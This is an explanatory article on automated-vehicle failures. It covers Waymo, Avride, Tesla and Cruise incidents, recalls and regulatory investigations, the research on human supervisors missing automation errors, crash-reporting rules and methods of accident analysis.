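The cause, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), was a conflict between two of Waymo's design goals, that its cars wait for school buses and that they avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. Using these predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way, while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

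The feature for keeping out of the way existed before the August release, but Waymo says it had not previously produced this behaviour. The new prediction method changed the information that later stages of the software received. A component can therefore receive unfamiliar inputs even on familiar roads if engineers change another component that feeds it.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

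But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA that five more violations occurred in November, after Waymo had told the district about the updates. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, since the installation took until 17 November. But by late January 2026, Austin had counted 23 violations and said they had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. Both districts asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

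At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and then drove past it because a remote assistant mistakenly told it that the bus's signals were not active, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Correcting the August fault could not have prevented this. Atlanta's count also begins three months before the August release, so any violations in those months must have had another cause.

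On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the date Waymo said it had finished the remedy. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

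Neither statement shows how much the correction helped. Waymo's cars used the faulty software widely for about two months, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, while the period between the correction and the query included about nine months of school. If the rate of violations had stayed the same, about four-fifths of them would have come after the correction, so a majority is compatible with either a large improvement or none. Calculating the rate would require the number of incidents in each period, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that the total is not public. An absence of citations is also weaker evidence than an absence of violations, since the violation that Waymo identified as its first did not lead to a citation.

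### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that a car might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

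The car had already detected the water, so better detection would not have corrected this fault. The filing does not explain why the response depended on the type of road. One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane is dangerous and most water on roads is shallow, so a car that stopped for every puddle would often put people at risk unnecessarily.

Waymo had no software remedy ready, so on the day of the incident it narrowed its cars' operational design domain (ODD), using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that the final remedy was still under development and asked for an amended report.

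In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, despite the restriction. Waymo then suspended its service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The company had believed it could correct the software without interrupting service.

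### Closed freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. As a result, its cars began to encounter freeway construction zones, where closures, cones and workers change how the lanes can be used.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled freeway closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. Elliot Slade, a passenger on one trip that month, told CBS News that his car sped up after passing construction signs and flashing lights. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

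In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it attributed the problem to software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A car that does not recognise a construction zone needs better perception, but one that recognises the zone and enters it to avoid something else needs better planning. Waymo does not state how many of the 13 cars made each mistake.

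The remedy dealt with both possibilities. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave construction zones more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and increased the help available from remote staff. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June.

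On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. The second incident did not involve a construction zone, so even a perfect fix for the first fault might not have prevented it.

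California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from all California freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV considered the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, even after an earlier restriction and corrective measures.

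Waymo responded that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". In earlier disputes, it has pointed to its overall crash rate. But Waymo went further than California required and stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The DMV has set no date for lifting its restriction.

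### Avride and ordinary driving

Some driving systems also fail in situations that are not rare. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber and had an estimated 200 cars at the time. The regulator had received reports of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury, and the rest caused only property damage.

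NHTSA's staff watched a video of each crash. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. In NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), investigators wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which they treated as a reason to investigate rather than a conclusion.

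*Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) describes a car that hit the door of a parked truck and another that merged into a van while avoiding a truck. Every Avride car had an operator in the driver's seat, but Jones found only one crash report that mentioned an attempt to intervene. Avride said in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2026) that most of the cars were travelling slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events. It also said it had made technical and operational changes in response to each incident.

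In August, Avride recalled the software in 223 cars because they could move sideways without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride attributed this to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the system could make inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence". This resembles the problem of the confident classifier, but Avride does not say whether the cars had met anything unlike their training data, and drivers often change lanes beside another vehicle.

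Avride reported that it had already corrected this fault with three software updates, released between January and March 2026, which all its cars had received by 27 April. The updates restricted sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the software detected a possible conflict. In July the company began adding a collision warning for the operator in case the behaviour recurred. The recall does not cover every failure that NHTSA described, because a car can hit a stopped vehicle ahead or an object in its own lane without moving sideways.

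### Why a repair may not hold

A fix can be too narrow because engineers usually know a fault from a few recorded incidents, and they may correct what those incidents have in common but leave the broader weakness. After the incidents in Phoenix, Waymo concentrated on planned closures that its cars had entered by a ramp. A better record of planned closures does not help a car that enters a closed lane from the lane beside it. A general rule such as "never cross a line of cones" would cover more cases, but drivers sometimes have to cross one, for instance when a police officer directs them through.

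Engineers may also find a real fault that explains only some of the incidents. Suppose faulty prediction causes 60% of a company's school-bus violations, and obscured lights, mistaken remote assistants and other problems cause the rest. Fixing the prediction fault completely would still leave 40% of the violations. The company may believe it has solved the whole problem, because every test for that fault now passes.

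New software can also break something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. The change that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses was apparently meant to improve their predictions. A regression can be much more common than the hazards engineers are trying to remove. In the long-tail example, each hazard occurs once per 100 million miles, so one new fault that occurs once per million miles cancels the benefit of fixing 100 hazards. Companies can reduce this risk by testing each release in simulation and on recordings of past driving, but these tests can find a regression only if they include a situation that triggers it.

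Repairs to the rarest faults are also the hardest to verify. If a hazard causes a failure once per 100 million miles on average, a fleet has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of driving the next 100 million miles without a failure even if the repair did nothing. That chance falls to 5% at about 300 million miles (the statistical "rule of three"). A fleet that drives two million miles a week would need almost three years to go that far, and the company would have changed the software many times by then. Engineers can test the repair sooner by simulating the hazard, if they know what triggers the failure and can reproduce it realistically.

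Fixes for more common faults can be tested in much less time. Waymo received 12 citations for passing school buses in the 50 days between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At that rate, the chance of two weeks without a citation would be only about 3%, so two such weeks during school term would have been good evidence that the rate had fallen. They would not have shown that it had fallen to zero, because a fault ten times rarer would still have about a 70% chance of producing no citations in two weeks.

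### Restricting where and when the cars drive

When a company cannot yet repair a fault, it can narrow the ODD so that its cars avoid the hazard. This makes the task easier without making the software more competent. The company does not need to know why the software failed, and it can impose the restriction within hours, as Waymo did after the flood in San Antonio. The restriction also covers related hazards that nobody has discovered. If 300 of the 1,000 kinds of hazard in the long-tail example occur only on freeways, keeping the cars off freeways avoids all 300, including those the fleet has never encountered.

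A restriction only works if someone can tell in advance where the hazard will be. A company can exclude every freeway because freeways are on the map, but it cannot exclude floods as precisely, because a storm may flood a road before forecasts and maps show it. Excluding a wide area around each storm prevents many safe trips, while excluding a narrow area leaves some cars exposed to flooding. Suspending service in six cities was a very wide restriction, and it left people there without the service even on dry roads.

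Restrictions can also move risk to other roads. Suppose a robotaxi can make a trip by driving 20 miles on the freeway, where its software makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles on average, or 30 miles on city streets, where the average is every 150,000 miles. The chance of a mistake is one in 5,000 on either route. A mistake on the freeway may be worse because a car at 65 mph has almost five times the kinetic energy of one at 30 mph, but city streets have more pedestrians and cyclists. Whether keeping robotaxis off the freeway reduces expected harm depends on these differences and on how people travel if they decide not to take a robotaxi.

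The company also loses experience of the excluded conditions, which it needs to repair the software and show that the repair works. The DMV will not allow Waymo's driverless cars back on California's freeways until the company demonstrates that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards there. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over when the software makes a mistake. These tests put people at less risk if the specialists are attentive, but a small number of supervised cars will encounter rare hazards less often than a large commercial fleet would.

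## Why do human supervisors miss the errors?

Companies often ask a person to supervise driving software they do not yet trust to drive alone. Waymo's test specialists, Avride's operators and ordinary Tesla owners all have this job. With a supervisor, a crash happens only if the software makes a dangerous error and the person fails to correct it.

Suppose driving software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles on average, and the supervisor misses one error in 100. The pair would crash once per million miles (1/10,000 × 1/100). This calculation is correct if 1/100 is the chance that the person misses an error at the moment the software makes one. But people often use a miss rate measured under other conditions, such as a test in which alert drivers expect something to happen.

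Supervisors may miss many errors because the situations that cause the software to fail are also difficult for people. Suppose a driver misses 1% of hazards in clear weather and 40% in fog, and drives in fog 2% of the time. The driver's average miss rate is then about 1.8%. But if half of the software's errors happen in fog, the driver misses about 20% of all its errors, more than ten times the average.

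The person's attention may also fall as the software improves. The figures in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Miles between software errors | Errors the supervisor misses | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 17,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 111,000 |

The software becomes ten times better between the second and third rows, but the share of errors that the supervisor misses becomes twelve times larger, so crashes become more frequent. A person who drives without automation and crashes once every 200,000 miles would be safer than any of these pairs of software and supervisor.

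### Research on monitoring

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate, which includes watching for rare faults. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it.

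Taking over a process is also harder than controlling it all along. Manual skills deteriorate without practice, yet an operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual skill. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a phone may have two seconds to work out what the car and the traffic are doing.

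Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, mostly of trained staff in control rooms. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and found that automation complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave 24 students three tasks from a simplified flight simulation. The students tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system corrected engine faults. When the automation missed a fault, the students had to notice and correct it themselves. For some students the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for the others it alternated between about 56% and 88%. Students in the constant-reliability group noticed roughly a third of the automation's failures, compared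 with roughly four-fifths in the other group.

Another 16 students, who only had to monitor the engines, detected failures well. This suggests that the competing tasks caused much of the problem, and it fits the Tempe crash, where the operator had a phone within reach. The result also suggests that Bainbridge's half-hour limit is not universal, although each session lasted only 30 minutes. The automation in this experiment failed many times in an afternoon, whereas a driver may go months without seeing a serious failure.

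Complacency can also develop over weeks on real roads. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, followed 20 volunteers for a month in a study published in 2021. Ten of them had cars that could steer as well as control speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the result is consistent with the laboratory work.

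### Two fatal crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in a Model S near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the road. The car drove under the trailer at 74 mph without braking, and Brown died. According to a reconstruction, he had about ten seconds to see the truck and react. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor Brown noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The bright sky may have made the trailer hard to see, but an attentive driver would probably have noticed it within ten seconds.

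The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design let him disengage from driving for long periods.

Knowing that a system makes mistakes may not be enough to keep a driver watching it. Walter Huang had reportedly complained about Autopilot before he died on 23 March 2018 in Mountain View, California, when his Tesla Model X hit a concrete barrier between a freeway lane and an exit. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. Seven seconds before impact, the car began to steer left while following another vehicle. Three seconds later it was no longer following that vehicle, and it then accelerated to about 71 mph. It detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that Autopilot's limitations, Huang's overreliance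 on it and his distraction, probably by a game on his phone, together caused the crash.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began a broader investigation in August 2021, after 11 reports that Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes before closing the investigation on 25 April 2024. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excludes 489 of those crashes, mostly because they lacked data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use.

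The other 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, for instance on a wet surface. In the remaining 111, drivers accidentally switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, and the car left the road. Cruise control could stay on in these cases, so a driver might not realise that the car had stopped steering itself. NHTSA counted 14 deaths, all in the frontal collisions.

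Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal collisions, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of these Autopilot crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could determine the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. These figures cover only crashes, so they omit the times a driver noticed the hazard and intervened in time. They show that inattention contributed to many crashes, but not how often Autopilot users are inattentive.

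NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. The drivers had passed Tesla's engagement checks and still crashed. Autosteer also switched off when a driver adjusted the steering, whereas the competing systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought this discouraged drivers from staying involved, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much. It concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for software that could do so much of the driving.

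### The recall and the query into it

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas in the United States with Autopilot. In its report to NHTSA, Tesla said that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep their attention on the road and their hands on the wheel. It accepted that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent "misuse", by which it meant inattention. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

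The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and let the car suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" that much analysis showed these changes would improve safety.

On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update. That count alone does not show whether the update reduced the crash rate, which also depends on how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so the drivers who most want to look away from the road are the least likely to use that part.

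### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more advanced product, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also steers through city streets and makes turns. Despite its name, it is still a Level 2 system, and Tesla now calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

One federal investigation examines whether FSD detects when sun glare, fog, dust or other conditions impair the car's cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time to respond. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. By then it had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, an update by Tesla might have prevented only three of the nine. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* adds that Tesla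 may be under-reporting such crashes. NHTSA was still gathering evidence on 2 July 2026, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2.88 million Teslas, into traffic violations such as running red lights. At the start it had 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle.

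Crashes at emergency scenes have also continued. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones and flares in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active when Digital Trends reported the case. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further fatal US crashes in which companies' filings listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged, though this does not establish that either system caused the crashes.

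### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla argues that its cars crash less often when drivers use Autopilot. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.29 million without it, compared with a US average of one per about 670,000 miles.

The main objection is that the two figures cover different kinds of crashes. Tesla largely receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. If the US average covers all police-reported crashes, it corresponds to about one airbag crash per 3.7 million miles (670,000/0.18). This reduces Autopilot's apparent advantage from more than tenfold to about twofold. The correction is rough because Tesla also counts crashes that set off some other devices, such as seat-belt tensioners.

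Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids most of this problem, but people use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The type of road may therefore explain much of the difference in crash rates. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot that Tesla's data had missed, for example because a car had no mobile connection or the impact damaged its antenna.

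Tesla's position on responsibility has had mixed success in court. In August 2025, a Florida jury found the company 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million in damages. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

### When the supervisor is somewhere else

Driverless taxis can ask remote staff for help. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus on a remote assistant's mistaken advice. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No". Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

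The supervisor in this case turned a correct response into an error. Remote assistance improves safety only if the assistant makes fewer mistakes than the software would on the questions the software sends, and the car does not rely too heavily on a mistaken answer.

A stricter rule would let the car pass only if the software and the assistant both judged the signals inactive. Suppose that when the signals are active, the software wrongly judges them inactive 10% of the time and the assistant does so 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.2% of the time. If glare or a poor camera angle misleads both, they are wrong together more often than that. The car would also wait unnecessarily more often, because either the software or the assistant could keep it stopped.

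### Would better supervision help?

Gaze monitoring can catch a driver who looks at a phone, as the driver in Tempe did. Since 2024, Tesla's main driver monitor has been a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to Tesla's manual, as reported by Digital Trends, this monitoring does not work if someone covers the camera, if the light is poor, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads. A car could disable the driving system whenever the camera cannot see the driver's eyes, but this would also inconvenience attentive drivers.

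Gaze monitoring also does not show what a driver notices. Bainbridge similarly pointed out that plant operators who are required to write down readings can do so without taking them in. Gaze monitoring is therefore better at preventing long distractions than at ensuring that the driver understands the traffic.

Hazard alerts can bring attention back at the right moment, but only if the software detects that a human needs to step in. FSD's warnings about poor visibility depend on this ability, which is why NHTSA is investigating that ability. Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" for rare events that people must notice quickly, though each added alarm can also fail. After an alert, the driver still needs time to look up, understand the scene and act, and at 70 mph a car travels about 63 metres in two seconds.

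A second operator helps most if the two people watch independently. If each then misses 30% of the software's errors, together they miss 9%. But if each relies on the other and misses 60%, together they miss 36%, which is worse than one person who misses 30%. Giving only one of them a recording task, as Uber originally did, can reduce this risk by making it clear who must watch the road. A second operator also costs another salary, and isn't an option for private car owners.

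Removing the human supervisor eliminates complacency, but nobody then catches the errors that the supervisor would have caught. In the invented table, removing the supervisor would make crashes 20 times as frequent in the second row, but only 11% more frequent in the last row, where the supervisor already misses nearly every error. Bainbridge argued that failures which develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

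Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026 in the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Later that month a petitioner alleged, citing three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. A passenger who noticed a Cybercab speeding would have no brake pedal to press.

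## How are these accidents investigated?

A serious crash involving an automated car in the United States can lead to separate investigations by the police, two federal agencies, state regulators and the company, and sometimes to a court case. The investigators use much of the same evidence for different purposes, so their conclusions can differ without contradicting each other.

### Who investigates, and for what purpose

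The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent similar ones, but it cannot force anyone to adopt them. The company involved can take part as a "party" to the investigation, because it has the data and the engineers who understand them. US law does not allow the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which keeps the search for causes separate from the dispute over who should pay.

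NHTSA looks for safety defects. It usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which its staff review reports and ask the company for data. They then either close the case or, as with Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which involves more detailed testing. After a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy was adequate, as it did with Waymo and the school buses.

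Courts decide who is liable for the harm and can divide the responsibility, as the Florida jury did in Tesla's Autopilot case. But courts hear only the cases that people bring, and a settlement may keep the evidence private.

### How crashes reach the regulator

NHTSA learns of many crashes through its Standing General Order (SGO). The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and sets two deadlines.

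| Deadline | Systems covered | Crashes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 systems | Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys. For an ADS, also any crash after which a vehicle is towed away |
| The 15th of the following month | ADS only | Less serious crashes with more than $1,000 of expected damage, or with less damage if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

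A crash counts if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so handing over control just before impact does not exempt a company from reporting it. The company must report what it learns from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, even if the information is unverified. It must also update its five-day reports when it receives important new information. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

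Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. These are among the most useful items for outsiders judging whether the software was competent. The order also covers only crashes, so Waymo did not have to report under it when its cars passed school buses or entered closed freeway lanes without hitting anything. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents if it learns of them in other ways.

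The European Union's AI Act has a broader duty that requires providers of high-risk AI systems in many fields to report serious incidents, such as deaths, to national authorities, generally within 15 days. The duty depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which an amendment postponed to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty does not apply to road vehicles, which the EU regulates mainly through separate approval rules.

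### Methods for finding causes

Investigators often start with an event chain, a list of what happened in order, such as the table of the last six seconds in Tempe. For each event, they ask whether the accident would still have happened without it. The causes they find depend partly on where the list begins. A chain for Tempe that starts six seconds before impact includes the software's errors and the operator's glance downwards, while one that starts in 2017 also includes Uber's decision to remove the second operator.

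A fault tree works backwards from the accident. The analyst writes the harmful event at the top, asks what could have produced it, and asks the same about each cause. An "and" gate joins causes that must occur together, and an "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient. If the causes are independent, the probability at an "and" gate is the product of their probabilities. At an "or" gate it is close to their sum, as long as the probabilities are small.

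Suppose a robotaxi can fail to brake for a pedestrian in three ways: its camera and lidar both miss her, its software wrongly predicts her path, or its brakes fail. The camera misses 1% of pedestrians and the lidar misses 2%. If these misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.02% of pedestrians. The software wrongly predicts 0.05% of paths, and the brakes fail 0.0001% of the time. In total, the robotaxi fails to brake in about 0.07% of encounters. A lidar that missed a tenth as many pedestrians would only reduce this to about 0.05%, because most of the failures come from wrong predictions.

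But the two sensors may not fail independently, since dark clothing reflects little visible light and may also reflect little of the lidar's laser light. If the lidar misses half of the pedestrians that the camera misses, both sensors miss one pedestrian in 200, and the total rises to 0.55%, nearly eight times as high. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault or blind spot makes several safeguards fail together. A fault tree also includes only the causes the analyst thought of.

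The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model compares safeguards to slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that the holes move and change shape, so they will line up eventually, although this may take longer than the system's working life. The paper also describes "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures to work more efficiently. Uber's weak enforcement of its phone policy may be an example.

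The model is easy to understand, but it does not explain how one safeguard affects another. For example, adding a second operator can make the first less attentive.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) that focuses on these interactions. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller may be a program, a person or an organisation. It acts on something, receives feedback about the result, and relies on a model of the current situation. Accidents happen when the controllers do not keep the system within safe limits, often because the feedback is missing or the model is wrong. This can happen even when every component works as designed.

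CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies STAMP to an accident that has already happened. The analyst works through these steps:

1. Define the hazard and the limits that should have prevented it.
2. Draw the control structure, from the machine up to managers and regulators.
3. Ask what each controller should have done, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable with the information available.
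4. Look for weaknesses that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or commercial pressure, and recommend changes.

CAST does not produce probabilities. It also has no obvious stopping point, because nearly every organisation involved in an accident could have done more. The analyst may therefore end up with a long list of recommendations and little guidance on which would prevent the most harm.

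### Hazards when nothing has broken

Car makers have a separate standard for competence failures, ISO 21448, published in 2022 and titled *Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the function is inadequate. Hazards from malfunctioning electronic systems are covered by ISO 26262.

Engineers using ISO 21448 look for functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits on performance, and for the conditions that trigger them. In Tempe, the software's failure to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk was a functional insufficiency, and Elaine Herzberg's crossing triggered it. They sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They test the system to find unknown hazards, then address the known ones by improving the design or restricting the system's use.

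Unknown hazards are difficult because engineers cannot count them directly. Engineers have to argue from testing and experience that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard provides a process for making this argument but does not solve the long-tail problem.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. Cruise (2024) later released two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes.

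At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car, which had no driver or passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The Cruise software had identified the pedestrian correctly and predicted that she would leave the car's lane in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this may have broken a California law that requires drivers to take care and slow down for people in crosswalks.

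About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's forecasts showed their paths crossing. But the software checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route, so the car did not slow down. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

The woman landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before impact, ran over her and stopped. It began to pull over 0.05 seconds later, and dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again because her body made one wheel turn differently from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. She survived with severe injuries.

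Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had started braking when she landed, but it sent the braking command about half a second later. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two collisions, and a driver would need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, then more than a second to stop. But Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

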